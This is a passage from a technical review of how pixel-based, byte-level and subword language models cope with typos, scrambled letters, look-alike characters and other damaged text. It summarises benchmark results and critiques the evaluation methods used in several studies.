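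The small effect of the other kinds of noise is harder to interpret, because the researchers added noise to the fine-tuning examples as well as to the test, so both models could learn what damaged words look like. Rust and colleagues showed how much fine-tuning can teach in a separate experiment, where they fine-tuned PIXEL on English drawn in a font that replaces every letter with a small icon of an object or animal. Nobody can read such a font at first sight, but the fine-tuned model labelled 93.9% of parts of speech correctly. Its accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive did fall, from 89.6% to 72.9%. The Zeroé results also come from single training runs, so small differences between the models there mean little.

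### Typing errors after training on clean text

Tang and colleagues removed this complication by fine-tuning their models on 24,000 clean examples and adding simulated typos only to the test. Besides MNLI, they used SST-2, where a model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The table gives percentage accuracy at each typo rate. RoBERTa is a subword model similar in design to BERT, but trained for longer on much more text.

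| Task and model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | Relative accuracy loss at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 20.4% |
| SST-2, PIXEL-base | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 3.5% |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 | 8.3% |
| MNLI, BERT | 76.2 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 | 23.7% |
| MNLI, PIXEL-base | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 7.2% |
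| MNLI, RoBERTa | 83.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 | 19.2% |

On film reviews, BERT is more accurate than PIXEL at a typo rate of 20%, but PIXEL is more accurate at 40%. If accuracy changed linearly between those rates, the two models would be equal at about 24%. On MNLI, BERT stays ahead at every typo rate tested, although the two are almost level at 40%. BERT is therefore the better choice of the two for ordinary, lightly misspelled English, even though typos reduce PIXEL's accuracy by a much smaller proportion.

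PIXEL's accuracy on film reviews did hold up, though. Guessing gets about half of the reviews right. At the 40% typo rate, BERT had lost about 44% of its margin over guessing, while PIXEL had lost about 8%. PIXEL also did slightly better at 40% than at 20%, which typos can't explain, so differences of about a point in this table are probably due to chance.

RoBERTa beat PIXEL at every typo rate on both tasks. On film reviews, its relative loss was less than half of BERT's, although both models read subword tokens. Training on more text evidently gave RoBERTa higher clean accuracy and, on film reviews, much of the robustness that PIXEL got from reading pixels. The extra text helped less on MNLI, where RoBERTa lost 19.2%. No pixel model in the comparison had training comparable to RoBERTa's, so the results don't show what PIXEL would gain from it.

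Pixel models also differ in robustness. PIXEL-M4, a later version trained on four languages, fell from 85.2% to 77.4% on film reviews, a relative loss of about 9%, slightly more than RoBERTa's.

Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models on English MNLI examples and tested them in German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. PIXEL averaged 43.5% accuracy and BERT 37.6%, though BERT was 11 points ahead in English. A subword model splits words in unfamiliar languages into fragments, as it does with typos. But RoBERTa, also a subword model, averaged 50.6%, and two models pretrained on about a hundred languages averaged 67.5% and 71.9%.

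### The difficulty of fine-tuning

These scores come from fine-tuning runs that worked, but many PIXEL runs failed. Tang and colleagues trained BERT and PIXEL on MNLI ten times at each of six learning rates, using different random starting points. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. BERT learned the task in all 60 runs, while PIXEL learned it in 33 and never at the highest or lowest rate. Raising the rate from 0.00004 to 0.00005 reduced PIXEL's successes from nine out of ten to none, and its average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 36.4%, close to what guessing would give.

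PIXEL also needs longer training and more examples than BERT. Even with extended training, three of its ten runs never learned the task. The successful runs reached their best accuracy after a median of 21 passes through the data, against 3 for BERT. With 2,000 labelled film reviews, BERT reached 89.9% accuracy and PIXEL 65.9%. With 8,000, BERT reached 91.9% and PIXEL 77.9%. Some PIXEL runs fitted 24,000 training reviews almost perfectly but classified only about 68% of new ones correctly.

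The problem seems to be what PIXEL learns by filling in missing squares. Tang and colleagues froze each pretrained model and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, to see how much the model already represented about whether a review was positive. BERT reached 86.1%, compared with 92.3% when they trained the whole model. PIXEL reached 66.7%, compared with 85.9%. Without any pretraining, PIXEL reached only 54.0%, so pretraining helps, but the model still has to learn much of what the task requires during fine-tuning.

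A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers reran training from two random starting points where PIXEL had failed to learn MNLI. Only one of ten runs from the original model succeeded, compared with 19 of 20 runs from versions of PIXEL already fine-tuned on another language task, either recognising paraphrases or sorting Bible verses by topic.

Tang and colleagues caution that their pixel and subword models differ in architecture, training data and training objective, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of using pixels. This caveat also applies to the robustness results, because PIXEL's small losses could come partly from its pretraining, which never required it to identify exact tokens.

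### Perplexity in a pixel model that writes text

Pixel models that can write are harder to build, because a picture of text has no obvious next token to predict. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, avoided this problem by drawing each token separately. They started from the design of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, and replaced the table that converts token numbers into vectors with a lookup that retrieves a picture of the token, 50 pixels by 20. A linear layer then turns the picture into a vector. The font size varies so that short and long strings both fill the frame. The model still predicts the number of the next token. The researchers trained it and an ordinary subword version on the same books and Wikipedia text.

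They measured robustness mainly by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, and the formula averages over the n tokens of the text. A model that narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, so lower is better. Yang and colleagues replaced random characters in English passages with others from a fixed list. With half the characters replaced, the subword model's perplexity rose from 269 to 79,457 and the pixel model's from 139 to 485.

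These numbers greatly exaggerate the difference between the models, because the pixel model still depends on a tokenizer. Each of its pictures shows one of the 32,001 pieces in a subword vocabulary, and the tokenizer decides where each picture begins and ends. The noise tests assume that a damaged sentence splits in the same places as the clean one, but in practice it usually wouldn't. A tokenizer that split "doctro" into "doct" and "ro" would produce two pictures, each with its letters scaled to fill the frame, and neither would look like the picture of "doctor". The tests therefore shield the pixel model from the changes in splitting that cause the subword model to fail. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption but leave the problem open.

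The subword model also had to predict the damage. Ordinary perplexity scores a model on predicting the same tokens it reads, so strange text worsens the score however well the model understands it. Suppose a reader already knows the next word is "house", but each of its five letters has an even chance of being swapped for one particular look-alike. There are 32 equally likely spellings, so even this perfect reader gives the one that appears a probability of 1 in 32. The pixel model doesn't seem to have had to predict the damage. Its vocabulary holds only the original pieces, and if the damaged sentence keeps the clean sentence's tokens, the natural targets are the clean tokens.

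The subword model's high score also shows that perplexity is a poor measure here. A model that gave all 32,001 pieces the same probability would score 32,001. With only a fifth of the characters replaced, the subword model did worse than that, scoring 46,543, because it gave high probability to ordinary text and very little to the damaged text. A fairer test would damage the passage, leave its last word intact, and compare how well each model predicts that word.

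Yang and colleagues also tested classification, which doesn't require a model to predict damaged text. They trained a film-review classifier on top of each model and reported that noise lowered accuracy by 0.3 for the pixel model and 0.6 for the subword model. The smaller drop for the pixel model agrees with the results for PIXEL. But a fall of 0.6 would leave the subword model at 40% or below on a task where guessing gets about 50%, which is hard to explain. The pixel model also had the benefit of the clean sentence's splits again.

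### Rendered text in a vision-language model

Instead of training a pixel model from scratch, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *See the Text*, adapted Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a vision-language model already extensively trained to read text in pictures. Their method, SeeTok, draws the user's text in letters 7 pixels high and gives the model the image. The model still answers in ordinary tokens. Because the original model was poor at following instructions drawn as images, they trained small add-on layers on 658,000 examples of such instructions.

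The table compares the original model on typed text, the original model on drawn text, and SeeTok on drawn text. In the first three tests, the model answers factual questions and is given relevant Wikipedia passages. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and in SST5 the model rates the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale.

| Test | Typed text | Drawn text, original model | Drawn text, SeeTok |
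|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 41.9 | 37.6 | 43.5 |
| NQ | 29.3 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| PopQA | 24.6 | 20.2 | 24.3 |
| MMLU | 61.9 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
| SST5 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 44.4 |
| Average | 37.3 | 27.3 | 37.8 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that SeeTok matches typed text on average while using less than a quarter as many input tokens. Without SST5, however, typed text averages 39.4 and SeeTok 36.1. On MMLU, which relies most on knowledge, SeeTok is 9.4 points behind. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the image route, which was trained on far less text, and the MMLU score kept rising as they added training examples. The weakness is common in vision-language models. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which compares the same questions in typed and drawn form, shows that many models lose accuracy on the drawn version and that very small type and brush-style fonts widen the gap.

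On altered MMLU questions, SeeTok lost less accuracy than the original model did on typed text, whether the alterations were typing errors, added accents and similar marks, or changes to whole words. But the original model started 9.4 points ahead, so SeeTok became the more accurate of the two only where the original model lost over 9.4 points more. The whole-word changes replaced words with synonyms, reordered them or deleted them. Because SeeTok lost less even on these changes, and a synonym doesn't break a word into odd fragments, part of its steadiness probably comes from its lower starting accuracy rather than from how it handles spelling.

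Xing and colleagues also compared internal representations of original and altered sentences, using a score that equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A sentence about how people read and its scrambled version scored 0.88 when given as images and 0.60 when given as typed text. They present this as evidence of robustness, but they don't report scores for unrelated sentences. If unrelated sentences also scored 0.85 as images, the 0.88 would be almost no evidence of robustness.

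Their own examples suggest this is a real possibility. They changed "She sipped her coffee slowly, savoring the rich aroma and warmth" into a garbled sentence about java and "the rich people warmth and". With drawn text this scored 0.86, almost as high as the scrambled sentence, although much of the meaning was gone. All the drawn-text scores lie between 0.81 and 0.92, whatever the damage. Yang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.89 (0.86 elsewhere in the paper) between the pictures of a clean and a damaged sentence, but they too give no figure for unrelated sentences.

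SeeTok's stated rationale is that people recognise words as whole visual objects and that scrambling preserves a word's overall shape. The experiments on single words don't support this, since people need to detect the letters separately and word shape contributes only a little. Xing and colleagues cite the study by Agrawal, Hari and Arun, among other sources, for the claim, but that study's model predicted how people read jumbled words from the shapes of single letters. SeeTok's method and results don't depend on the rationale, but the rationale is no reason to expect SeeTok to make the same mistakes as people.

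### Look-alikes, leet, swaps and scrambles

How much a model gains from reading pixels depends heavily on how the text is changed. Salesky and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, because they applied one kind of change at a time to every eligible word and trained none of the models on noise. The table gives BLEU before and after each change.

| Change to the text | Subword model | Pixel model | Relative loss, pixel model |
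|---|---|---|---|
| Latin look-alikes in Russian | 25.4 → 1.6 | 25.0 → 22.0 | 12% |
| Added vowel marks in Arabic | 32.1 → 1.7 | 31.6 → 25.2 | 20% |
| One swap of neighbouring letters in German | 33.6 → 1.9 | 35.1 → 25.9 | 26% |
| Scrambled inner letters in German | 33.6 → 6.5 | 35.1 → 16.9 | 52% |
| Leet in German | 33.6 → 0.7 | 35.1 → 1.2 | 97% |

The results for look-alikes and Arabic vowel marks fit the prediction that pixel models do best where the picture changes least and worst where letters change places. Vowel marks are a mild form of clutter that adds a few dark pixels around letters that stay in place. The results for swaps fit much less well, because the pixel model handled swaps almost as well as vowel marks. Its slices are probably wide enough to hold both swapped letters, so a single swap often leaves much the same ink in the same slice. Scrambling moves letters further, and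 the loss doubled.

Surprisingly, the pixel model failed completely on leet when every word contained digits, although "1" looks much like "l" and people who have never learned leet lose almost nothing when a prime contains letter-like digits. Salesky and colleagues point out that many leet substitutions rest more on convention than on appearance, and that in many fonts "4" looks no more like "a" than "7" looks like "z". Their pixel models did have a clear advantage when fewer words were in leet, leading by more than 5 points in German and French when up to 30% of words were affected.

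*Pixel-KWS* (2026) found the same ordering in a different task, where a system listens for a keyword that the user has typed. The researchers compared a version that draws the typed keyword with one that reads its characters, altering the keyword but not the audio. The drawing version had a lower error rate at every level of both look-alike and leet substitution. Look-alikes raised its error rate by 11.2% on one test set and 2.2% on another. Leet raised it by 22.1% and 8.9%, not much less than the 26.5% and 12.7% for the version that read characters.

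Typing errors are harder to place in this order, because Tang and colleagues' typos mix several of these changes with wrong keys and missing letters.

There is little sign that seeing words as images helps models unscramble them. Xing and colleagues gave their models 3,200 words with the letters in random order, such as "nad" for "and", and asked for the correct spelling. The original model solved 10.9% of them as typed text and 11.9% as images. SeeTok solved 12.5%, 50 more words than the original model solved as typed text. The test is harder than reading a jumbled sentence and more like solving anagrams, because the first and last letters also move and there is no context.

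Vision-language models can recover scrambled words in running text, and sometimes do so unasked. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 systems transcribed 500 printed English pages on which about 7% of the words had scrambled inner letters. The correct transcription kept the scrambled spelling, but olmOCR-2-7B, a vision-language model specialised for documents, silently restored the original word in 59% of cases, and the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B did so in 27%. Two traditional text-recognition programs, which have essentially no language model, restored none.

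These programs also worked from pixels, so pixel input alone doesn't turn "prbolem" into "problem". That takes knowledge of which words exist and which fit the sentence. When the researchers examined the layers of a related model, Qwen3-VL-4B, they found that it restored a word only if the model's internal representation of the scrambled spelling stayed close to that of the original. It restored up to 10% of words of four to six letters and none of eight letters or more. Gemini-3-Flash, one of the strongest models in the comparison, also restored none of the scrambled words, but this isn't evidence that it failed to recognise them, because its task was only to copy the page.

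## Robustness without pixels: byte-level models, better tokenizers and larger models

A model can learn to restore damaged words from text alone, so part of the pixel models' advantage may come from having no tokenizer. Reading bytes, improving the tokenizer or training the model better might work as well as reading pixels.

### Why one wrong letter changes so many tokens

Replacing random characters changes a token sequence far more than deleting words at the same rate. At a rate of 10%, Tao and colleagues counted 0.66 to 0.86 edits per token for replaced characters across five tokenizers, and 0.09 to 0.11 for deleted words.

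Part of that ratio arises because a 10% rate affects more words when it applies to characters than when it applies to whole words. Replacing 10% of characters changes at least one letter in about 41% of five-letter words, while deleting 10% of words affects only that 10%. The gap per edit is narrower. Changing one character alters 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, because several fragments replace the word's usual token, while deleting one word alters 1.0 to 1.7.

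Corrupted characters disrupt tokenization more when they are scattered than when they are clustered. When Tao and colleagues corrupted the same share of characters in runs of twelve instead of one at a time, token edits fell from 0.73 to 0.36 per token. Ordinary typing errors are therefore close to the worst case, since there is usually only one in a word.

If broken tokens cause the trouble, a model that reads single characters should mostly avoid it. The researchers tested this by training four models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. Three were subword models, and the fourth, CANINE, reads characters. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. With words deleted, all four kept 85% to 90%. Reading characters therefore reduced the loss from damage that breaks tokens but did not eliminate it.

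### Grouping bytes into words

The simplest byte-level models need a lot of computation because their sequences are long. Altıntaş and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 tokens per English word for ByT5's byte vocabulary, against 1.1 to 1.8 for the thirteen other tokenizers they compared. Most of a model's computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, and part of it grows with the square of the length. Newer byte-level models therefore group bytes into larger units before doing most of the computation.

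*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that splits text into words at the spaces. A small encoder network turns the bytes of each word into one vector. A much larger backbone network processes the sequence of word vectors and predicts a vector for the next word, and a small decoder network spells out that word byte by byte. A typo inside a word doesn't lengthen the sequence that the backbone processes, because "doctro" still gets one vector. But the encoder has to learn to give "doctro" a vector close to that of "doctor".

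To a first approximation, the cost of processing a text is the length of the sequence times the number of parameters it passes through:

cost = words × backbone parameters + 2 × (bytes + words) × encoder parameters

The factor of 2 covers the encoder and the decoder, which are the same size and each read one extra marker per word. In the largest version, the backbone has 9.2 billion parameters, and the encoder and decoder have 55 million each. At about six bytes per word, that comes to roughly 10 billion operations per word. The subword model used for comparison has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1.45 tokens per word, which also comes to roughly 10 billion. The word-based model can have a larger backbone for about the same amount of computation because it runs the backbone fewer times.

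On clean text, the two designs performed about equally. At the largest size, the hierarchical model scored 32.0% on the MMLU exam questions and the subword model 32.6%. The hierarchical model did much better, however, on one version of a test that asks for the last word of a story (43.1% against 25.6%).

The researchers shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of the questions, or put everything in capitals. The hierarchical model lost less accuracy than the subword model under every change and at all three model sizes. Capitals lowered the subword model's accuracy three times as much as the hierarchical model's. Given the opening "The quick brwon", the hierarchical model continued with the fox and the lazy dog, while the subword model wrote "-out of the 1980s".

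Neither model had much accuracy to lose on some of these questions. The robustness test averaged four multiple-choice tasks where guessing gets 25%, and on two of them the largest subword model scored below 34% on clean text. Its clean-text average across all four was slightly higher than the other model's, at 42.5% against 40.8%. That lead can't explain a threefold difference, so the advantage for capitals is probably real.

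Splitting at spaces has a weakness that these tests didn't cover. "P l a n e t" becomes six one-letter words, which the backbone has to put back together. The original rule keeps "P.l.a.n.e.t" whole. Neitemeier and colleagues also tried a rule that splits at punctuation, to handle Chinese and computer code. It scored higher on most clean tests, but it would cut "P.l.a.n.e.t" into six pieces too.

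### Letting the model choose the chunks

A model can also learn where to split text into chunks. H-Net, a byte-level model by Hwang, Wang and Gu, applies a learned transformation to its internal vectors for each byte and the byte before, then compares them. If the two point in broadly opposite directions, the model starts a new chunk. A penalty during training pushes the average chunk length towards a target. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026) raised that target gradually from 5 bytes to 6.5 instead of fixing it at 6.

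They compared their models with subword models of the Llama 3.2 design, trained on the same kind of English web text. To test robustness, they damaged the text of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model must choose the most sensible of four endings to a short passage. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the larger pair of models. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Text | Subword model, 1.5 billion parameters | Byte-level model, 1.3 billion parameters |
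|---|---|---|
| Clean | 49.0 | 54.9 |
| Spaces added | 29.7 | 31.3 |
| Characters deleted | 26.6 | 28.7 |
| Random capitals | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Characters repeated | 26.9 | 29.9 |
| All capitals | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of the five alterations | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Dang and colleagues present this as a large gain in robustness, but the byte-level model also started almost six points ahead. It lost 42% of its accuracy, and the subword model lost 43%. In a smaller pair, the byte-level model lost more of its accuracy than the subword model, 41% against 31%, because the subword model was only 13 points above guessing on clean text and had little accuracy to lose. It is fairer to compare how much of their margin over guessing the models lost, which was about 89% for the subword models at both sizes and about 78% for the byte-level models.

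The byte-level models were somewhat more robust, but they still scored close to chance on everything except all capitals. With random capitals, the byte-level model lost nearly all its ability to choose the right ending, whereas Pelli and Tillman's readers lost only about 15% of their speed to alternating capitals. A capital letter has a different byte from its lowercase form, and words like "rAnDoM" are rare in normal training text.

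The chunk boundaries may also be part of the problem. They depend on the bytes, so a wrong letter could move them, much as it moves the boundaries between subword tokens. Dang and colleagues show where their model cuts clean text but not where it cuts damaged text. The gradual target raised average accuracy on altered text only slightly, from 30.8% to 31.6% in the larger model and from 30.5% to 30.7% in the smaller one.

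### Compute and sequence length

The byte-level model's lead on clean text in the HellaSwag test probably comes partly from extra computation, although the two models had similar numbers of parameters. Dang and colleagues trained on sequences of 8,192 bytes, equivalent to 1,732 tokens. The larger byte-level model's chunks averaged 4.37 bytes, so its main network processed about 1,875 chunks per sequence, slightly more than the subword model's 1,732 tokens. Its other layers processed all 8,192 bytes.

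When Neitemeier and colleagues matched computation instead, the byte-level lead on clean text mostly vanished. Models with equal theoretical computation didn't always train at the same speed. At the largest size, a training step took 4.5 seconds for the hierarchical model and 4.7 for the subword model, but at the middle size the hierarchical model took 2.3 seconds and the subword model took 1.6.

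The balance changes when the text doesn't suit the tokenizer. When the researchers continued training their English models on German, the subword model needed 1.9 times as much computation per document, because the tokenizer cut German words into many fragments. On Chinese, it needed 2.3 times as much under the rule that also splits at punctuation. Heavily misspelled English has a similar but milder effect, because the tokenizer also splits misspelled words into more tokens.

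### Fourteen tokenizers in otherwise identical models

Altıntaş and colleagues changed only the tokenizer, whereas studies that compare byte-level and subword models usually change the whole architecture. They trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters from the same starting point and on the same mixture of documents in five languages. Native speakers then altered simple questions with typing errors, missing accents, unusual formatting and other changes.

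The table shows five of the models. Typing noise covers typos, keyboard slips, scanning errors and missing letters or spaces. The last column multiplies clean accuracy by the share that survived all the alterations, so it only roughly estimates accuracy on altered questions.

| Tokenizer | Clean accuracy | Relative loss, typing noise | Relative loss, all alterations | Approximate accuracy on altered questions |
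|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 18% | 17% | 63% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 80% | 18% | 22% | 62% |
| XGLM | 86% | 23% | 22% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 | 87% | 22% | 26% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 | 86% | 22% | 26% | 64% |

TokenMonster had the smallest relative loss despite a vocabulary of only 32,000 pieces, learned entirely from English. Its algorithm looks ahead before choosing where to split the text, and it limits how many token sequences can represent the same word. For example, many tokenizers have separate pieces for "hello" with and without a space in front, while TokenMonster treats them as one. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains its robustness.

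But TokenMonster also had the lowest clean accuracy. The last column gives each model's estimated accuracy on altered questions, and all fourteen fall between 62% and 67%. The robust tokenizers mostly lose less accuracy because they start lower, so choosing one would do little to increase the number of correct answers.

Reading bytes helped with some kinds of error but not others. The byte-level model lost 6% on English spelling mistakes, against an average of 14% for all the models. It lost 17% on English typos and 19% on keyboard slips, both slightly more than average. The test sets are too small to rank the models on each kind of error, but nothing in these results suggests that reading bytes solves ordinary typos.

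Some errors don't split a word into more tokens. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week" made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, although both words are common and each is a single token.

### Repairs to an existing tokenizer

Developers can try to repair how an already trained subword model handles tokens. A method by Phan and colleagues does this without retraining, by calculating the probability of each possible next byte from the model's token probabilities. When Altıntaş and colleagues applied it to their model with Gemma 2's tokenizer, the average relative loss fell from 26% to 17%, matching TokenMonster. But the repaired model answered fewer questions correctly, because its clean accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. The loss from English typing noise stayed at 16%, and answering 40 questions took several hours instead of a few minutes.

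In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead removed rarely used intermediate pieces from the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding merges these pieces into longer ones but also keeps the originals. Qwen's tokenizer, for example, still has a piece for "includ", although text nearly always contains "include", "including" or another complete form. Such pieces rarely appear in training, so the model learns little about them, but a typo can make them appear in its input. The misspelling "asssembly" splits into "ass" and "sembly".

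LiteToken targets tokens that rarely appear on their own and nearly always have the same few neighbours. These made up 4% to 10% of the English vocabulary in six widely used tokenizers. When one appears in a text, LiteToken splits it into smaller pieces, and the tokenizer merges these again without re-forming the original token. "Corruptions", which Qwen's tokenizer had split into "cor" and "ruptions", becomes "corruption" and "s". The model needs no further training.

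Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 questions, each altered so that it would produce one of the removed pieces. These changes lowered Qwen3-8B's answer score by 1.78 with the original tokenizer and by 0.82 with the repaired one. For Qwen3-32B, the drop shrank from 0.98 to 0.29. Only part of the reduction came from better answers to the altered questions, where scores rose from 79.66 to 80.16 for the smaller model and from 83.12 to 83.30 for the larger. The rest came from slightly lower scores on the clean questions. The repaired models also nearly always scored lower on six ordinary benchmarks, usually by less than half a point.

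The test favoured LiteToken because every alteration targeted a weakness that LiteToken removes. It would presumably help less with typos that produce other fragments. The small drops show that models of this size handle one damaged word in a question well, even with their original tokenizers.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps the tokenizer and changes the vector that each token receives. In an ordinary model, the vectors for "doct" and "doctor" start out unrelated. The paper's method uses a fixed formula to build each vector from the token's bytes and their positions, and one learned layer converts it to the size the model needs. Tokens that share bytes in the same positions therefore get similar vectors.

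In a test with 110 pairs of prompts, one clean and one with a single-character typo, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in 55.5% of pairs, compared with 47.3% for an ordinary model of the same design, a difference of nine pairs. Both models were small, with 124 million parameters. The new vectors also gave slightly better predictions on clean text.

This similarity measure is the same fixed-slot matching that failed to explain human reading. Before the learned layer, the cosine similarity between two tokens is the number of bytes that match in the same position, divided by the square root of the product of their lengths. "Doct" and "doctor" score 4/√24, or 0.82. But "compute" and "commute" score 6/7, or 0.86, although they mean different things, and the paper names this pair as a weakness. Swapping two letters lowers the score as much as replacing them, so the formula has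 no transposed-letter effect. A missing letter can lower the score even more. "Dctor" would score 0.18 because it shares only its first letter with "doctor" in the same position.

### Training on damaged text

Developers can also leave the tokenizer alone and add misspelled text to the training data. Tao and colleagues tried this first with BERT models that convert sentences into vectors. They replaced half of the training pairs with pairs of a clean sentence and its damaged version, so that the model learned to give both the same vector. With 10% of characters replaced, the model kept 59% of its clean performance instead of 52%, but it did slightly worse on clean text. Training on damaged characters didn't help with deleted words, but training on a mixture of several kinds of damage made the model more robust to damaged characters without making it less robust to deleted words.

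They then added damaged examples while training two Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions. The models sorted news stories into four topics and judged whether film reviews were positive. The table shows their percentage accuracy at different rates of random character replacement.

| Model and task | Training | Clean | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | Clean text | 67 | 67 | 62 | 46 |
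| | With damaged text | 68 | 69 | 67 | 59 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, reviews | Clean text | 90 | 79 | 71 | 57 |
| | With damaged text | 87 | 77 | 68 | 62 |
| 7 billion parameters, news | Clean text | 76 | 76 | 76 | 61 |
| | With damaged text | 72 | 73 | 71 | 66 |
| 7 billion parameters, reviews | Clean text | 91 | 83 | 71 | 55 |
| | With damaged text | 91 | 88 | 77 | 74 |

The largest gain, 19 points for the larger model on film reviews, came with no loss on clean text. In two of the four cases, however, clean accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points, though Tao and colleagues describe it as essentially unchanged. In those two cases, the models trained on damaged text were also worse at 10% and 20% damage, and better only at 30%, where most words contain an error. Training on damaged text may therefore reduce accuracy on text with ordinary typos.

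Another result suggests that part of the gain has little to do with spelling. The researchers continued training a group of models on text with either damaged characters or damaged words, and measured how much 10% character damage shifted the models' probabilities for the next token, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 0.69. The average shift fell from 0.30 to 0.17 after either kind of training. The two averages come from partly different groups of models, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a model can't learn how "doctor" gets misspelled from sentences with missing words.

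Retraining only the last four layers of finished models on damaged text made their outputs more stable under noise, but their accuracy on tasks collapsed to nearly zero. A smaller learning rate avoided the collapse but gained only 5 to 8 points on film reviews.

### Larger models and scrambled words

Large subword models can read text that their tokenizers should make nearly unreadable. Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, gave several language models scrambled sentences to restore. GPT-4 did this almost perfectly, reducing the edit distance to the original sentence by 95% even when all the letters of every word were in random order. The other models did much worse in that condition.

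This ability isn't new, since GPT-4 is now several generations old, and it also shows that a model can learn its tokens' spellings well enough to recover the original words from unfamiliar fragments. The surrounding sentence helps a great deal because context usually makes clear which word a set of letters stands for, as Sperduti and Moreo found with BERT. In Xing and colleagues' test, a much smaller model solved only about one in nine scrambled words without a sentence around them.

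*Word Form Matters* (2025) found that language models rely more on a scrambled word's letters than on the surrounding context to recover the word. Particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, gathered the information about letters, and they worked in much the same way however badly the word was scrambled. People, by contrast, turn to context when the letters aren't enough, according to the paper. The contrast may be weaker, because context recovered little of the speed that Pelli and Tillman's readers lost when letters were replaced.

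Larger models handle some kinds of damaged text better, but not all. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. As the models grew, the relative loss of accuracy from English typing noise fell from 20% to 15% to 9%, and accuracy on unaltered text rose. But the loss from text in decorative Unicode characters stayed at 57% to 60% at all three sizes. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size. That holds for their average over all the alterations, but size clearly helped with typos.

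The predictions of larger models can even change more than those of smaller ones when the text is damaged. In Tao and colleagues' comparison of 18 open models, 10% character damage shifted the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5's instruction-following models by 0.31 at 3 billion parameters and 0.36 at 72 billion. This may not be a weakness, because a model that detects many errors in a text should change its predictions to expect more of them. The measure requires the model's full list of probabilities, which commercial services don't give out, so Tao and colleagues couldn't test the strongest models.

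### Look-alike characters as bytes

Bytes carry no information about a letter's appearance, so nothing in them links a Cyrillic letter to the Latin letter it resembles. In bytes, the digit 1 is no closer to "l" than the letter "x" is, so a byte-level model should not handle "p1anet" better than "pxanet" unless its training data included such spellings. By contrast, M4T3R14L primed people to recognize MATERIAL almost as well as the correct spelling did.

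A byte-level model can still cope with a few look-alike characters by using the remaining letters. In Altıntaş and colleagues' test, which swapped Latin letters for look-alikes, ByT5's relative loss was 6%, against an average of 11%. But the loss was only 3% with two subword tokenizers, XGLM's and Phi-3's. The difference between 6% and 3% is about one question in 40, and the result is not evidence of a special advantage for bytes.

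Unicode has extra alphabets for decoration, such as circled, script and full-width letters. Most people can read them easily, but their codes differ from those of plain letters, so a byte-level model gets unfamiliar input. On questions written in these styles, ByT5 lost 58% of its accuracy, close to the average loss of 59%. XGLM, whose tokenizer first turns decorative letters into plain ones with a standard Unicode conversion called NFKC, lost 9%.

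This normalization helped with decorative text more than any change of architecture or vocabulary in the comparison. But it can't be undone, and it turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so the model can no longer distinguish m² from m2. It also leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged, because Unicode classifies them as letters of another alphabet.

NFKC doesn't remove most clutter either. With spaces between the letters, XGLM's relative loss was 61% and ByT5's was 69%. With hyphens, XGLM's was 63% and ByT5's was 67%, and with upside-down letters, XGLM's was 87% and ByT5's was 73%. The spaced and hyphenated versions still contain every original byte in the right order.

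## Tests of people and vision-language models on the same images

The experiments on human reading and on language models used different texts and measures, so they can't show how close any model comes to a person. Since 2025, a few research groups have shown people and vision-language models the same images and asked both for the words. Most of these images go far beyond typing errors and contain extreme clutter, with letters cut apart, printed over one another or formed out of shading.

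### Spliced idioms and overlaid words

For *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues made two sets of images. For the Chinese set, they took 100 four-character idioms, cut the characters horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined pieces of different characters into new shapes. For the English set, they took 100 eight-letter words and printed the first half of each in red and the second half in green on top of it, so "hard" and "ware" overlap in the image for "hardware".

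Ten native speakers read the images in random order and got every one right. Nine models of the time did very badly. The best score on the idioms was 5.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with an idiom counted only if all four characters were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on the English words, with 20%.

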